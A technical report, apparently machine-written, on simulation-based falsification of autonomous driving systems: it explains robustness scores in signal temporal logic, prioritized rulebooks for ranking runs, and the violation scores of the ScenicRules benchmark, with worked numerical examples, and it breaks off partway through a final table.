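# Multi-objective falsification with prioritized rulebooks for autonomous driving

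## Testing a driving system by searching for its failures in simulation

Falsification tests a system by searching for inputs that make it fail. An engineer writes down the rules the system must follow, connects the system to a simulator, and runs a search procedure that varies the simulated conditions until the system breaks a rule. In autonomous driving, the system is the software that drives one car, called the ego vehicle, and the conditions include the road layout, the weather, and the speeds and positions of other road users. A run is one simulated drive and its recorded trajectory, which includes the movements of other road users. A counterexample is a run in which the ego vehicle breaks at least one rule.

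Driving has many rules, and they can conflict. To avoid a collision, a car may have to leave its lane or brake hard enough to throw its passengers forward. Multi-objective falsification with prioritized rulebooks ranks the rules and steers the search towards runs that break the most important ones. The search itself uses an ordinary loop that works just as well for a single rule.

Road tests alone are not enough. Dosovitskiy, Ros and colleagues point out in *CARLA* (2017) that some situations, such as a child running into the road, are too dangerous to stage, and that a single instrumented car will never meet enough rare events. Formal proof is mostly infeasible too. Engineers can verify some hardware and software by model checking, which automatically and exhaustively examines the states a system can enter. But a moving car has a continuum of states, and Fainekos and Pappas noted in *Robustness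 of Temporal Logic Specifications for Continuous-Time Signals* (2009) that verification is in most cases undecidable for such systems. The remaining option is systematic testing, and falsification is a form of it that searches for failures.

### One pass through the loop

*ScenicRules* (Chang, Beyazit and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for driving systems, includes a short example of a scenario program, which describes a family of driving situations and leaves some quantities open. In the example, the ego vehicle drives straight across a four-way intersection while a second car follows its own lane, and the ego vehicle brakes when any object comes too close. The program lets the second car's speed range from 7 to 10 metres per second, the distance that triggers braking from 10 to 20 metres, and the braking force from half to full.

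The sampler, the part of the falsifier that chooses the parameters of the next run, picks one value from each range, such as a speed of 9.6 metres per second, a braking distance of 12 metres and a force of 0.7. The simulator places the cars and moves time forward in small steps. At each step, the driving software receives the state of the scene and returns throttle, brake and steering. The sample configuration in ScenicRules' manual, *Falsification of Driving Systems*, caps a run at 180 steps. When the run ends, a monitor scores the trajectory by how close the ego vehicle came to breaking the rule, or how badly it broke it. The sampler uses the score to pick new values for the next run. The same configuration sets the number of iterations at thirty. Chang and colleagues report about 20 seconds per iteration, so thirty iterations take about ten minutes.

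A common method divides each range into equal buckets and uses the scores from earlier runs to choose which bucket to draw from next. With five buckets, each covers 0.6 metres per second of the second car's speed range. If runs from the top bucket keep producing counterexamples, the sampler draws from that bucket more often. Samplers that use earlier scores are called active, while passive samplers draw at random or follow a Halton sequence, a fixed list of points that spreads evenly over the ranges.

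Passive sampling is still useful. In *VERIFAI*, Dreossi, Fremont and colleagues (2019) recreated a 2017 crash in Tempe, Arizona, in which a car turning left hit an autonomous car, and neither the driver nor the software could see the other car coming. They varied the starting positions at random to work out how much advance warning a "smart intersection" would have to give to prevent the crash. They generally recommend passive samplers for finding varied cases, and note that active samplers quickly find many similar counterexamples.

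### The tools

The scenario programs are written in Scenic, a probabilistic programming language introduced in *Scenic* (Fremont, Kim and colleagues, 2020). A program defines a probability distribution over scenes and over the behaviour of the agents in them, and it can include constraints that rule some scenes out. A car's behaviour is a sequence of actions that may be random and may depend on other objects, so a simulated driver can brake when the ego vehicle comes close. In the intersection example, Scenic picks the intersection and the ego vehicle's lane at random, and the falsifier controls only the values whose ranges are marked for it.

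VerifAI, a toolkit built by Dreossi and colleagues, runs the search. It contains the samplers and the monitor, sends each set of parameters to the simulator, receives a trajectory, and stores every counterexample as a row in an error table whose columns are the parameters. It treats the simulator as a black box, so it needs no equations for the car or for any neural network inside it. In one test, the ego vehicle had to steer around a disabled car behind traffic cones, using a neural network to estimate its distance to the cones. The search could vary the positions and orientations of the objects, the disabled car's colour, and the ego vehicle's cruising speed and reaction time. It found that when the disabled car was orange, the network missed the cones, so the ego vehicle began its lane change too late and crashed.

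CARLA is a simulator that renders towns with pedestrians, traffic, weather and camera images. It logs collisions and the share of the car's footprint that lies in a wrong-way lane or on the pavement. It is still under development. MattRoweEAIF (2024), in *CARLA 0.10.0 Release with Unreal Engine 5.5!*, announced a move to a newer graphics engine, and MattRoweEAIF (2025), in *CARLA 0.9.16 Release*, added an NVIDIA model that restyles the older version's images from text prompts. MetaDrive is a less realistic but faster simulator. Li, Peng and colleagues (2021), in *MetaDrive*, report up to 300 frames per second on a standard PC, with road maps that the simulator assembles from blocks or imports from real recordings. It also ships with a driving policy trained by reinforcement learning, which is convenient to test. The choice of simulator limits which failures a search can find. For example,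 painting a car orange can't make it harder to detect for a system that reads exact positions from the simulator.

### Turning a run into a number

The monitor needs a rule it can compute. Such rules can be written in signal temporal logic (STL), a notation for statements about quantities that change over time. The simplest STL statements compare a function of the current state with zero. Two operators apply such a statement over a time interval. "Always" (G, for "globally") requires it to hold at every moment in the interval, and "eventually" (F) requires it to hold at one or more moments.

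Each formula also has a robustness, a number that measures the margin by which a run keeps or breaks it. For example, one rule in the experiments of *Parallel and Multi-Objective Falsification with Scenic and VerifAI* (Viswanadha, Kim and colleagues, 2021) requires the centres of the ego vehicle and any other vehicle to stay at least 5 metres apart at all times. If d(t) is the distance at step t, the rule is G(d(t) ≥ 5), and the margin at each step is d(t) − 5. Here is an invented run of five steps.

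| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance d (m) | 12 | 9 | 6 | 4 | 7 |
| Margin d − 5 (m) | 7 | 4 | 1 | −1 | 2 |

"Always" takes the smallest margin, so the robustness is −1 and the run breaks the rule by one metre at step 4. "Eventually" takes the largest, so the robustness of F(d(t) ≥ 5) on the same run is 7, because the cars began 12 metres apart. That formula would be useless as a safety rule, but "eventually" suits a goal such as reaching the destination, which the car need achieve only once. *Model Predictive Control for Signal Temporal Logic Specification* (2017) explains the minimum and maximum by treating "always" as a long "and" over time and "eventually" as a long "or". "Always" takes the minimum because an "and" fails if any of its parts fails.

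From here on, this report uses the violation score, which is the negative of robustness. A positive score means the run breaks the rule, and the higher it is, the worse the violation. For the distance rule, the score is the largest value of 5 − d(t), so the run above scores 1. A run whose closest approach is 6 metres scores −1, and one whose closest approach is 2 metres scores 3. ScenicRules uses the same sign convention. Other papers in this literature use the opposite sign, and some of them use the name "violation score" for a number that is negative when the rule is broken.

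A yes-or-no verdict is simpler than a score but gives a search little guidance. If the first twenty runs all keep the rule, a yes-or-no monitor returns twenty identical answers, while the scores show which run came closest to breaking it and so where to look next. Fainekos and Pappas define robustness as a bound on how far a signal can move without changing the verdict. A run that keeps the distance rule with a metre to spare would still keep it if every distance changed by less than a metre. A run that passes with a much smaller margin could fail with a little noise.

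### What a search can establish

A counterexample consists of particular parameter values and a recorded trajectory, which an engineer can replay to look for the cause and test a repair. However, it is evidence about the system inside the simulator, which simplifies the real world. In the original CARLA simulator, for example, a basic controller drove the other cars, and a pedestrian struck by a car disappeared and another appeared elsewhere shortly afterwards. Determining whether the real car would fail in the same way takes a track test or a good argument about the simulator.

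Finding no counterexample proves much less than finding one, because the search tries only a finite number of points within ranges that a person chose, and a failure may lie between the points or outside the ranges. Robustness helps a little, since if a run satisfies the specification by a wide margin, every trajectory close to it does too. But this extends to nearby parameter values only if they produce nearby trajectories, which isn't guaranteed when a neural network can stop detecting traffic cones because a parked car changes colour.

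A small random search can miss a controller's failures. Dreossi and colleagues trained a neural network to balance a pole on a moving cart, then tested it in 1,000 random settings of the cart and pole. It failed in 38 of them. At that rate, thirty random runs would find no failure almost one time in three. Even if thirty random runs produce no failure, the 95 percent upper confidence bound on the failure probability is still 9.5 percent.

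Even that kind of bound requires random or nearly random sampling. Viswanadha and colleagues computed confidence intervals for the probability of an unsafe run only for the Halton sampler, because it approximates random sampling. An active sampler searches for failures, so the share of failures among its runs is a poor estimate of how often the system fails in general. The probability also depends on the distribution defined in the scenario program, which may differ from real driving conditions.

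A search can also miss failures because of how the rules are combined. In another experiment, Viswanadha and colleagues sent the ego vehicle and five other cars towards an intersection and required the ego vehicle to stay at least 5 metres from each of the others. When they merged the five rules into one, so that only a run that broke all five counted as a failure, their sampler found no counterexample. A search on the same program with the rules kept separate and ranked did find runs that broke all five.

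### The blocked lane

Considering one rule at a time has been enough so far, but Chang, Xu and colleagues (2024) give a small example where it is not, in *Dynamic, Multi-Objective Specification and Falsification of Autonomous CPS*. The ego vehicle drives along a two-way road with no other traffic, and a stalled car blocks its lane. One rule requires the ego vehicle always to keep a safe distance from the stalled car, and the other requires it always to stay in its lane. It can get past only by crossing the centre line, so it cannot pass while satisfying both rules.

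The car could wait behind the stalled car without breaking either rule. But then it would never arrive, and any realistic set of rules includes one about making progress. With three rules, there are four drives worth comparing. Suppose the safe distance is 1 metre and the lane score is how far the car strays from its lane, in metres.

| Drive | Distance score | Lane score | Reaches its goal | Breaks a rule |
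|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stays in lane and hits the stalled car | 1 | 0 | no | yes |
| Crosses the line and passes with room to spare | −0.2 | 1.5 | yes | yes |
| Swerves too late, crosses the line and hits the car | 1 | 0.8 | no | yes |
| Stops and waits | −4 | 0 | no | yes |

The last column shows whether a run broke any rule, and it is the same for the sensible drive and the two crashes. A falsifier that checks only this will correctly report a counterexample on every run, but the engineer will learn nothing about the driving. Dropping the lane rule would fix this case, but it would also let the car wander over the centre line on an empty road. Adding up the positive scores also fails, because the careful pass totals 1.5 and the head-down crash totals 1, so the search would treat the careful pass as the worse failure.

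The conflict in this toy example also occurs on real roads. In *ScenicRules*, Chang and colleagues describe a Waymo car that swerved into the adjacent lane, nearly into oncoming traffic, when a scooter rider fell in front of it. Few people would call that a failure. They also ran a single scenario program, in which an oncoming car turns left across the ego vehicle's path, and found two quite different counterexamples. In one, the ego vehicle failed to yield and collided, while in the other it avoided the collision by swerving out of both its lane and the drivable area.

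Most people would immediately say which of those two runs is worse, because they think avoiding a collision matters more than keeping to a lane. The rules and their scores don't include that judgement, so someone has to add it. A rulebook does this by ranking the rules by priority, and the ranking may have to change as the obstacle gets closer.

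## How a rulebook ranks rules and compares two drives

Censi, Slutsky and colleagues introduced rulebooks in *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (2019). They worked at nuTonomy, a self-driving car company, and used rulebooks to specify how its cars should behave. A rulebook is a set of rules with a priority order. Each rule assigns a number to every run, and the priority order determines which numbers matter most when comparing two runs. This ranks runs from better to worse, though some pairs may remain unranked.

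### Rules and priorities

A rule is a function r that assigns each run x a number r(x) of zero or more. Zero means that the run fully satisfies the rule, and a larger number means a worse violation. Censi and colleagues put no other condition on the function, so an engineer can write it by hand or fit it to data. They also don't classify any runs as forbidden. A car sometimes has to choose among only terrible options, so the rules must be able to compare bad runs with worse ones.

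The violation scores used so far can fall below zero when a run keeps a rule with room to spare. Replacing every negative score with zero turns them into rules in Censi and colleagues' sense. In the stalled-car example, the ego vehicle that waited 5 metres behind scored −4 on the distance rule, and the one that passed with 1.2 metres to spare scored −0.2. If distance is the top rule and negative scores are kept, the waiting car wins, even though it never arrives. If they are replaced with zero, the cars tie on distance, and lower rules such as reaching the destination decide between them. *Risk-Aware Rulebooks for Multi-Objective Trajectory Evaluation under Uncertainty* (Wongpiromsarn, 2026) gives a similar reason for setting a threshold on each rule, below which all runs are equally acceptable. Without one, a system over-optimises the important rules and the others never affect the choice.

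The priority order is a preorder, which means that every rule is at least as important as itself, and if A is at least as important as B, and B as C, then A is at least as important as C. Two different rules can be related in three ways. One can have strict priority over the other, as collision avoidance has over the correct use of turn signals. They can have equal rank, where each is at least as important as the other, as in Wongpiromsarn's example of staying in the drivable area and respecting the direction of the lane. Or they can be incomparable, where neither is at least as important as the other, as in her example of the safety of property and the safety of animals.

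Engineers often draw a rulebook as a graph with the most important rules at the top. In one of Censi and colleagues' diagrams, rules 1 and 2 are incomparable and both rank above rule 5, but only rule 1 ranks above rules 3 and 4, which have equal rank. So incomparable rules can have different rules beneath them, while rules of equal rank always have the same rules above and below. Censi and colleagues point the graph's arrows at the more important rule, and Viswanadha and colleagues point them at the less important one. Viswanadha and colleagues also don't allow loops in the graph, so two rules can't have equal rank, because that would take an arrow in each direction.

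### From ranked rules to ranked runs

Run x is at least as good as run y if, for every rule that x breaks more badly than y, there is a higher rule that y breaks more badly than x. Writing x ≲ y for "x is at least as good as y", and r′ > r for "r′ has strict priority over r", the definition is:

x ≲ y if and only if, for every rule r with r(x) > r(y), there is a rule r′ > r with r′(x) < r′(y).

Run x is strictly better than y if x ≲ y holds and y ≲ x does not. If neither relation holds, the runs are incomparable.

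Suppose a rulebook for the stalled car contains only the distance rule and the lane rule, with distance ranked higher. The careful pass scores 0 on distance and 1.5 on the lane rule, while the car that stays in its lane and crashes scores 1 and 0. The careful pass is at least as good as the crash because it is worse only on the lane rule and is better on the higher-ranked distance rule. The crash is not at least as good as the careful pass, because it is worse on distance and no rule ranks above distance. The careful pass is therefore strictly better, whereas adding up the scores gave the opposite answer. The size of the lane violation doesn't matter here, so a car that strayed 15 metres from its lane would also beat the crash.

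The relation ≲ must be transitive to work as a ranking, meaning that if x ≲ y and y ≲ z, then x ≲ z. This isn't obvious, because x may beat y because of one rule and y may beat z because of a different one. Proving it requires showing that whenever x is worse than z on some rule r, x is better than z on a rule above r.

Among r and the rules above it, consider those on which the three runs don't all have the same score. Let t be one of these rules with none of the others above it. On every rule above t, the three runs then have the same score. If x were worse than y on t, x ≲ y would require a higher rule on which x is better than y, and no such rule exists. So x is no worse than y on t, and for the same reason y is no worse than z. Since the three scores on t aren't all equal, x is strictly better than z on t. But x is worse than z on r, so t can't be r and must rank above it, which completes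 the proof.

The choice of t depends on the rulebook being finite. The proof by Censi and colleagues does too, because it moves repeatedly from a rule to a higher one and must eventually run out of rules.

Transitivity rules out cycles in which A is strictly better than B, B than C, and C than A, so any finite set of runs has at least one that no other run beats. There may be several such runs, and they need not be equally good. Censi and colleagues prove that two runs tie only if they have the same score on every rule, so most pairs that a rulebook doesn't rank are incomparable rather than tied.

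If another run does better than an unbeaten run on one rule, it does worse on some other rule that is not lower in priority than the first. This follows from the definition of an unbeaten run, and Wongpiromsarn proves a version of it for planning under uncertainty. An engineer who asks why the car didn't take the alternative can always find such a rule to explain the choice.

### Four ways to deal with an obstacle

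Censi and colleagues illustrate the order with a car that meets an obstacle in its lane and has four possible trajectories. The obstacle blocks trajectory a. Trajectory b stays in the lane and gets past the obstacle, but comes too close to it. Trajectories c and d leave enough room but cross the lane boundary, and d is longer than c. For simplicity, three of the four rules score only 0 or 1, and the fourth measures the length of the path.

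| Trajectory | Blockage | Lane keeping | Clearance | Path length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1 | 0 | 1 | shortest |
| b | 0 | 0 | 1 | second shortest |
| c | 0 | 1 | 0 | second longest |
| d | 0 | 1 | 0 | longest |

The first rulebook ranks blockage highest and path length lowest. Lane keeping and clearance lie in between and are incomparable with each other. Four trajectories give six pairs to compare.

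Trajectory a loses to each of the others because it is worse on blockage, the highest-ranked rule, even though it is shorter than all of them and keeps its lane while c and d don't. Trajectories c and d have the same scores on the top three rules, so they are compared on path length, and c wins because it is shorter.

In the remaining pairs, b with c and b with d, neither trajectory is at least as good as the other. Trajectory b is worse than c on clearance, and c is worse than b on lane keeping. A trajectory can make up for being worse on one rule only by being better on a higher rule. The only rule above clearance or lane keeping is blockage, on which b and c tie. The same reasoning applies to b and d.

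The rulebook therefore ranks four of the six pairs, and no trajectory beats b or c. "Incomparable" doesn't mean "equally good". Trajectory b is incomparable with both c and d, but c is strictly better than d, so b can't be exactly as good as both. Censi and colleagues regard unranked pairs as an advantage because they leave the implementation free to choose where the specification's author has no preference.

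An engineer who does have a preference can add one priority to rank all four drives. With lane keeping above clearance, b beats c and d because it stays in its lane, and the order from best to worst is b, c, d, a. With clearance above lane keeping, the order is c, d, b, a. In both cases, the added priority decides only the two open pairs and leaves the first rulebook's other four comparisons unchanged.

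Censi and colleagues also tried both orders of the lane-keeping and clearance rules in a motion planner for nuTonomy's research car, a Renault Zoe, which had to overtake a stationary vehicle. The clearance rule measured how far the car's lateral distance from the stationary vehicle fell short of a threshold. With lane keeping ranked above clearance, the planner chose a path that kept the whole car in its lane but passed too close to the vehicle. With the order reversed, it chose a path that crossed the lane boundary.

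### Lexicographic order and Pareto dominance

A rulebook can rank every pair of rules or none of them, and each of these extremes gives a familiar way to compare runs.

If every rule has strict priority over the next, the rulebook is a single chain, and the order on runs is lexicographic, like the order of words in a dictionary, where later letters only break ties. The better of two runs is the one with the lower score on the highest rule where their scores differ, whatever they score on the rules below it. *Lexicographic Descent* (2024), which covers only rulebooks of this kind, notes that the resulting order on decisions is total, meaning that every pair is comparable. Both refined rulebooks in the obstacle example are chains, which is why they rank all six pairs.

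In a chain, even a small difference on one rule outweighs any difference on the rules below it. If the top rule measures a continuous quantity, such as impact speed, two crashes will almost never tie on it, so a crash at 8.01 metres per second will count as worse than one at 8.00 whatever else happens in the two runs.

One response is to allow some tolerance. *Approximate Multi-Objective Search Under Rulebooks* (Muhammetkulyyev, Salzman and Wongpiromsarn, 2026) lets a run exceed another's score on a rule by a chosen proportion before the difference counts against it. The number of unbeaten paths through a graph can grow exponentially with the graph's size, so planning is faster with a smaller set that approximates all of them. The paper's algorithm found such a set in less than a hundredth of the time that existing methods needed.

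But tolerance breaks transitivity, so it can't replace the exact order. Suppose there is one rule, and a run counts as at least as good as another if its score is at most twice the other's. Then a run scoring 3.6 is at least as good as one scoring 1.9, which is at least as good as one scoring 1, but the run scoring 3.6 is not at least as good as the run scoring 1.

At the other extreme, no rule has priority over any other. No higher rule can then make up for a worse score, so x ≲ y holds only if x scores no more than y on every rule. For x to be strictly better, it must also score less on at least one. This is Pareto dominance, the standard comparison in optimisation with several objectives. In the obstacle example, removing all the priorities leaves only one of the six pairs ranked, with c dominating d. Even trajectory a, which goes nowhere, is now unbeaten because it is the shortest.

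The same four trajectories and four rules give one ranked pair with no priorities, four with the partial order, and six with a chain. The priorities never contradict Pareto dominance. If x dominates y, x is worse than y on no rule and better on at least one, so x ranks strictly above y under any rulebook with those rules.

Under Censi and colleagues' definition, equal rank alone gives Pareto dominance. A weighted sum also requires merging the equal-ranked rules into one and choosing the weights, although *Risk-Aware Optimal Control with Rulebooks* (2026) and Wongpiromsarn both describe it as the case in which all rules have equal rank.

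### Changing a rulebook without overturning it

That merger is one of three operations that Censi and colleagues allow for developing a rulebook step by step. An engineer can add a priority between rules, merge rules of equal rank into one, or add a new rule below all the existing ones. Censi and colleagues prove that if run x is strictly better than run y, it remains so after any of these operations, and therefore after any sequence of them.

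Choosing between lane keeping and clearance was an example of adding a priority. This operation can rank two rules that had no order between them, but it can't reverse an existing ranking. So an engineer can't use it to put path length above blockage, because blockage already ranks higher.

An engineer merges two rules of equal rank by replacing them with a single rule whose score rises whenever either old score rises, such as a sum with positive weights. Suppose one run scores 0 and 3 on the two rules and another scores 2 and 0. Before the merger, the runs are incomparable. A plain sum gives totals of 3 and 2, so the second run is better. With a weight of 3 on the first rule, the totals are 3 and 6, so the first run is better. The choice of weights affects the order only of runs that were incomparable, because a run that was no worse on either rule and better on one has a lower merged score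 for any positive weights.

Only rules of equal rank can be merged. Lane keeping and clearance are incomparable, so an engineer must declare them equal before merging them. Declaring them equal is itself a way of adding priorities.

A new rule at the bottom can only break ties. It can't rank b against c in the obstacle example, because each is worse than the other on one of the middle rules, and only a higher rule could outweigh that. Ties are also rare. When the lowest existing rule is path length, the new rule matters only for runs of exactly the same length that also score the same on every higher rule.

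Adding a rule anywhere else can undo earlier comparisons. Suppose that trajectory d swings wider than c, and an engineer adds a rule requiring extra room beside parked vehicles, in case a door opens. Suppose too that d keeps this rule and c breaks it. The effect depends on where the new rule goes:

| Position of the new rule | Comparison of c and d |
|---|---|
| No new rule | c is better, because it is shorter |
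| Above path length | d is better |
| Incomparable with path length, below the other rules | incomparable |
| Below path length | c is better |

Placing the rule above path length reverses the earlier ranking of the two runs. Making it incomparable with path length leaves the runs unranked, and if the engineer later declares the two rules equal and merges them, the weights could produce any result. Censi and colleagues give the general argument for both cases and call the addition of a rule a "potentially destructive operation". In the extreme case, a new rule at the top decides every comparison between runs that score differently on it, whatever the old rulebook implied.

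This limits one of the uses they suggest, an international rulebook of rules that hold everywhere, to which each region adds its own, such as which side of the road to drive on. The theorem guarantees the international rulebook's comparisons only if the regional rules go at the bottom, and driving on the correct side of the road should not rank below passenger comfort. It would be safer to include a high-ranking rule about driving on the correct side of the road in the international rulebook from the start, and let each region specify which side that is.

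The theorem also doesn't cover changes to how a rule computes its score. Raising the clearance threshold can change which of two runs does better on clearance, and so which is better overall. But it can't change a comparison decided by a rule ranked above all the others. Censi and colleagues rely on this when they propose learning parameters such as the clearance threshold from data. They argue that if the safety rules are fixed at the top, even hostile data used to learn the parameters of lower-ranked rules can't compromise safety.

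This guarantee is useful to an engineer who keeps a list of counterexamples. If one run ranked as a worse failure than another under an early rulebook, it will still rank as worse after any number of permitted refinements, so refinements can only add detail to the list's ranking.

### Turning the order round for falsification

A planner can use a rulebook to find the best run, and a falsifier can use the same rulebook to find the worst. In their 2024 work on dynamic specifications, Chang and colleagues define one run as falsifying more than another by swapping the roles of better and worse. Run x falsifies more than run y if, for every rule that y breaks more badly than x, there is a higher rule that x breaks more badly than y. This is the condition for y ≲ x. The falsifier's order is the planner's order reversed, so it is transitive too and leaves the same pairs incomparable. Pareto dominance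 also reverses, so for a falsifier one run dominates another if it is at least as bad on every rule and worse on at least one.

Viswanadha and colleagues use the same reversed order and give an example with six metrics. Two runs have the same values on four of them. On metric 5 the second run is one point worse, and on metric 3 it is one point better. Metric 5 has priority over metric 3, so the second run is the more serious failure, and the search ranks it above the first.

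Because the order is partial, there can be several worst runs and several best ones. Viswanadha and colleagues' search keeps each counterexample unless it finds a worse one. Suppose a falsifier using the first rulebook has seen only trajectories b, c and d from the obstacle example. It would discard c, because d is worse, and keep b and d. A planner choosing among the same three would keep b and c. Once the falsifier finds trajectory a, it can drop b and d, because a is worse than either.

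Replacing negative scores with zero helps a planner, because it stops the car from seeking ever more distance at the expense of its other goals. But a falsifier loses information about how close a run came to breaking a rule. Chang and colleagues' 2024 definition keeps both positive and negative scores. Taken literally, it ranks a run that satisfies the top rule with 2 metres to spare as worse than one with 3 metres to spare, even if the second run breaks every other rule. Their search algorithm avoids this by recording only which rules a run breaks, and Viswanadha and colleagues' algorithm does the same.

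In another respect, the falsifier has an easier job than a planner, because it scores finished runs, in which the other road users' movements are known and every rule has a definite score. A planner has to choose before it knows what anyone else will do. Wongpiromsarn gives the example of a car travelling at 15 metres per second towards pedestrians on a pavement. The top rule is to avoid hitting them, lane keeping comes second, and traffic flow and comfort rank below that and are incomparable. If the car keeps its speed, it has a 0.1 percent chance of hitting someone. Slowing gently raises the chance to 1 percent, because some pedestrians take it as a signal to cross, though any collision would be at a lower speed. Braking hard to a stop or moving a metre sideways avoids a collision.

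If the top rule allows a collision probability of up to 0.1 percent, keeping speed is best because it breaks no other rule. If the top rule allows no collision risk, braking hard is best because it keeps the car in its lane. The rules are ranked the same way in both cases, but the best choice depends on how the planner scores uncertain outcomes.

A planner compares the options open to one car in one situation, while a falsifier compares runs with different parameters, in which other cars may be faster or closer. If collision avoidance is the higher rule, a collision that no driver could have avoided ranks worse than a careless swerve on an empty road. The order measures how bad the outcome was, so to learn whether the ego vehicle drove badly, an engineer must also find out whether it had a better option.

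## Turning driving rules into violation scores

A rulebook compares runs only by their violation scores, so its rankings make sense only if each score measures the right thing. For the ScenicRules benchmark, Chang and colleagues collected 19 driving rules from earlier work. They gave each rule a definition of when a run breaks it and a score that increases with the severity of the violation. Most of the definitions are formulas in signal temporal logic, but many of the scores differ from the robustness value that the logic provides.

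### Staying in the drivable area

One rule requires the ego vehicle to stay in the drivable area, the part of the map where cars may drive. Its formula is G(p(t) ⊆ R(t)), where p(t) is the car's outline seen from above at time t, R(t) is the drivable area, and ⊆ means the outline lies wholly inside it. The formula is only true or false, so it doesn't measure how badly a run breaks the rule. An obvious measure is the area of the car outside the drivable area. A car 4.5 metres long and 2 metres wide covers 9 square metres, so if a quarter of it is over the kerb, the score is 2.25.

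This measure stops increasing once the whole car has left the road. A car 1 metre beyond the kerb and a car 20 metres beyond it both score 9, so a falsifier can't rank the two runs, and a planner that has to leave the road gets no better score for staying close to it. Chang and colleagues therefore add the squared distance between the car and the drivable area, and take the largest total over the run.

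| Position of the car | Area outside (m²) | Distance from the road (m) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A quarter over the kerb | 2.25 | 0 | 2.25 |
| Just wholly off the road | 9 | 0 | 9 |
| 1 metre beyond the kerb | 9 | 1 | 10 |
| 20 metres beyond the kerb | 9 | 20 | 409 |

The distance stays at zero while any part of the car is on the road, so it affects the score only once the area outside the road has reached its maximum. Squaring the distance doesn't affect the ranking, because every car at a positive distance has the same area outside, and any quantity that grows with distance would put the runs in the same order. The square would matter only if an engineer added this rule's score to another's.

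The score is 0 whenever the whole car stays inside the kerb, whether it is 5 centimetres from the edge or in the middle of the road. A search for near misses therefore gets no help from this rule until part of the car is over the edge.

### The nineteen scores

The benchmark's other rules use a few physical quantities. In the table, "vulnerable road users" are pedestrians, cyclists and others without a vehicle around them.

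| No. | Rule | What the score measures | How it combines over the run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No collision with vulnerable road users | kinetic energy the ego vehicle loses plus energy the person gains | sum over everyone hit |
| 2 | No collision with vehicles | kinetic energy both vehicles lose | sum over vehicles hit |
| 3 | Drivable area | area outside plus squared distance | largest |
| 4 | Correct side of the road | area of the car on the wrong side | sum |
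| 5 | Time to collision, vulnerable road users | seconds short of the minimum | largest |
| 6 | Acknowledging vulnerable road users | acceleration above the permitted value | largest |
| 7 | Time to collision, vehicles | seconds short of the minimum, by analogy with rule 5 | largest |
| 8–9 | Clearance from vulnerable road users, off and on the road | metres short of the minimum | largest |
| 10–12 | Clearance from vehicles in front, left and right | metres short of the minimum | largest |
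| 13 | Speed limit | excess speed, squared | largest |
| 14 | Lane keeping | time steps spent partly or wholly outside the lane | sum |
| 15 | Lane centring | distance from the centreline | sum |
| 16 | Progress to the goal | area outside the target region plus squared distance to it | smallest |
| 17–19 | Comfort | jerk (the change in acceleration), and acceleration along and across the car | sum |

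For collisions, the formula checks whether two outlines overlap. The size of the overlap is a poor measure of harm, so the score uses energy instead. Suppose a car of 1,500 kilograms hits a pedestrian of 75 kilograms at 10 metres per second, and both then move forward at 9.5 metres per second. The car loses about 7.3 kilojoules and the pedestrian gains about 3.4, which add up to a score of 10.7. At half the speed, the score would be a quarter as large. Censi and colleagues had proposed a similar rule based on the energy transferred to human bodies, so that braking still reduces the violation when a car can't avoid a collision.

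Time to collision is the number of seconds until two road users would touch, under a given assumption about how they move. For vehicles, the benchmark assumes that both keep their current velocity. For vulnerable road users, it assumes that the ego vehicle keeps its velocity and the other person stops immediately. If the ego vehicle travels at 10 metres per second, 20 metres behind a road user moving in the same direction at 5 metres per second, the time to collision is 4 seconds for a car and 2 seconds for a cyclist. If the rule required at least 3 seconds in both cases, the ego vehicle would break it only behind the cyclist.

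The printed score for rule 7 appears to be a mistake. It is the same as the score for rule 6, an acceleration minus a threshold, but rule 7 has nothing to do with acceleration. The table above gives the score that would match rule 5. The ScenicRules manual doesn't settle the question, because its worked examples are a speed limit and a clearance rule.

Rule 6 applies when the ego vehicle is heading towards a person faster than a set speed and will soon come within a set distance of them. The vehicle must then brake at a set rate or harder. If the required rate is 2 metres per second squared and the vehicle brakes at only 0.5, the violation score is 1.5.

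Even for a simple rule such as a speed limit, the choice of measure can change which violation scores worse. For a limit of 45 kilometres per hour, Censi and colleagues give three measures: whether the car exceeds the limit, how long it does so, and that time multiplied by the highest excess. Chang and colleagues square the highest excess and ignore time. Suppose one car reaches 60 and is above the limit for 2 seconds, while another drives at 50 for 10 seconds. The first measure scores the two cars equally, the second and third score the slower car worse, and the squared excess scores the faster car worse.

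| Score | 60 km/h, 2 seconds | 50 km/h, 10 seconds | Worse run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | 1 | 1 | tie |
| Time above the limit | 2 | 10 | the slower car |
| Time × highest excess | 30 | 50 | the slower car |
| Highest excess squared | 225 | 25 | the faster car |

Progress is an "eventually" rule, so its score is the smallest value over the run. A car that stops 30 metres short scores 909, and a car that enters the target region scores 0 even if it later drives out.

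Lane keeping, lane centring and comfort have no formula in temporal logic, so Chang and colleagues define them as quantities to minimise, such as the total distance from the centreline. The benchmark treats a positive score as a violation, so almost any real drive breaks the centring and comfort rules, because cars drift from the centreline and accelerate. A rule that every run breaks cannot guide a search that records only which rules were broken. For centring, Chang and colleagues note that the remedy is to choose a deviation threshold and require the car to stay below it.

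For rules that add up values over time, the score also depends on how long a run lasts and how often the simulator records it. A car that spends two seconds outside its lane scores 20 on rule 14 at ten steps per second, and 40 at twenty. The step length is constant within one search, but a long run can still get a higher violation score than a short one in which the car drove equally well.

### Opposite signs

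Papers in this field differ on which sign means failure, and Chang and colleagues' paper uses both: robustness in its appendix and violation scores in its rule table. Here are the results for a rule that requires 2 metres of clearance, with Censi and colleagues' scores for comparison:

| Closest approach | Robustness | Score in the rule table | Score under Censi and colleagues' definition |
|---|---|---|---|
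| 1.5 m | −0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 3 m | 1 | −1 | 0 |

The ScenicRules manual uses the convention in the last column, since its scoring functions return zero whenever the car keeps the rule. In falsification papers that score runs by robustness, the search is for the lowest number, so the same run can be a "minimum" in one paper and a "maximum" in another.

### The largest violation or the total

In the software, an engineer writes each rule as a Python function that scores one time step, then names the method for combining the scores, usually the maximum or the sum. Switching between the two means changing one word, but it can reverse which of two runs scores worse. Two invented runs past a line of parked cars illustrate this, again with a required clearance of 2 metres.

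| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Largest | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run A, distance (m) | 3.0 | 2.5 | 0.8 | 2.6 | 3.0 | | |
| Run A, violation (m) | 0 | 0 | 1.2 | 0 | 0 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Run B, distance (m) | 1.6 | 1.5 | 1.4 | 1.5 | 1.6 | | |
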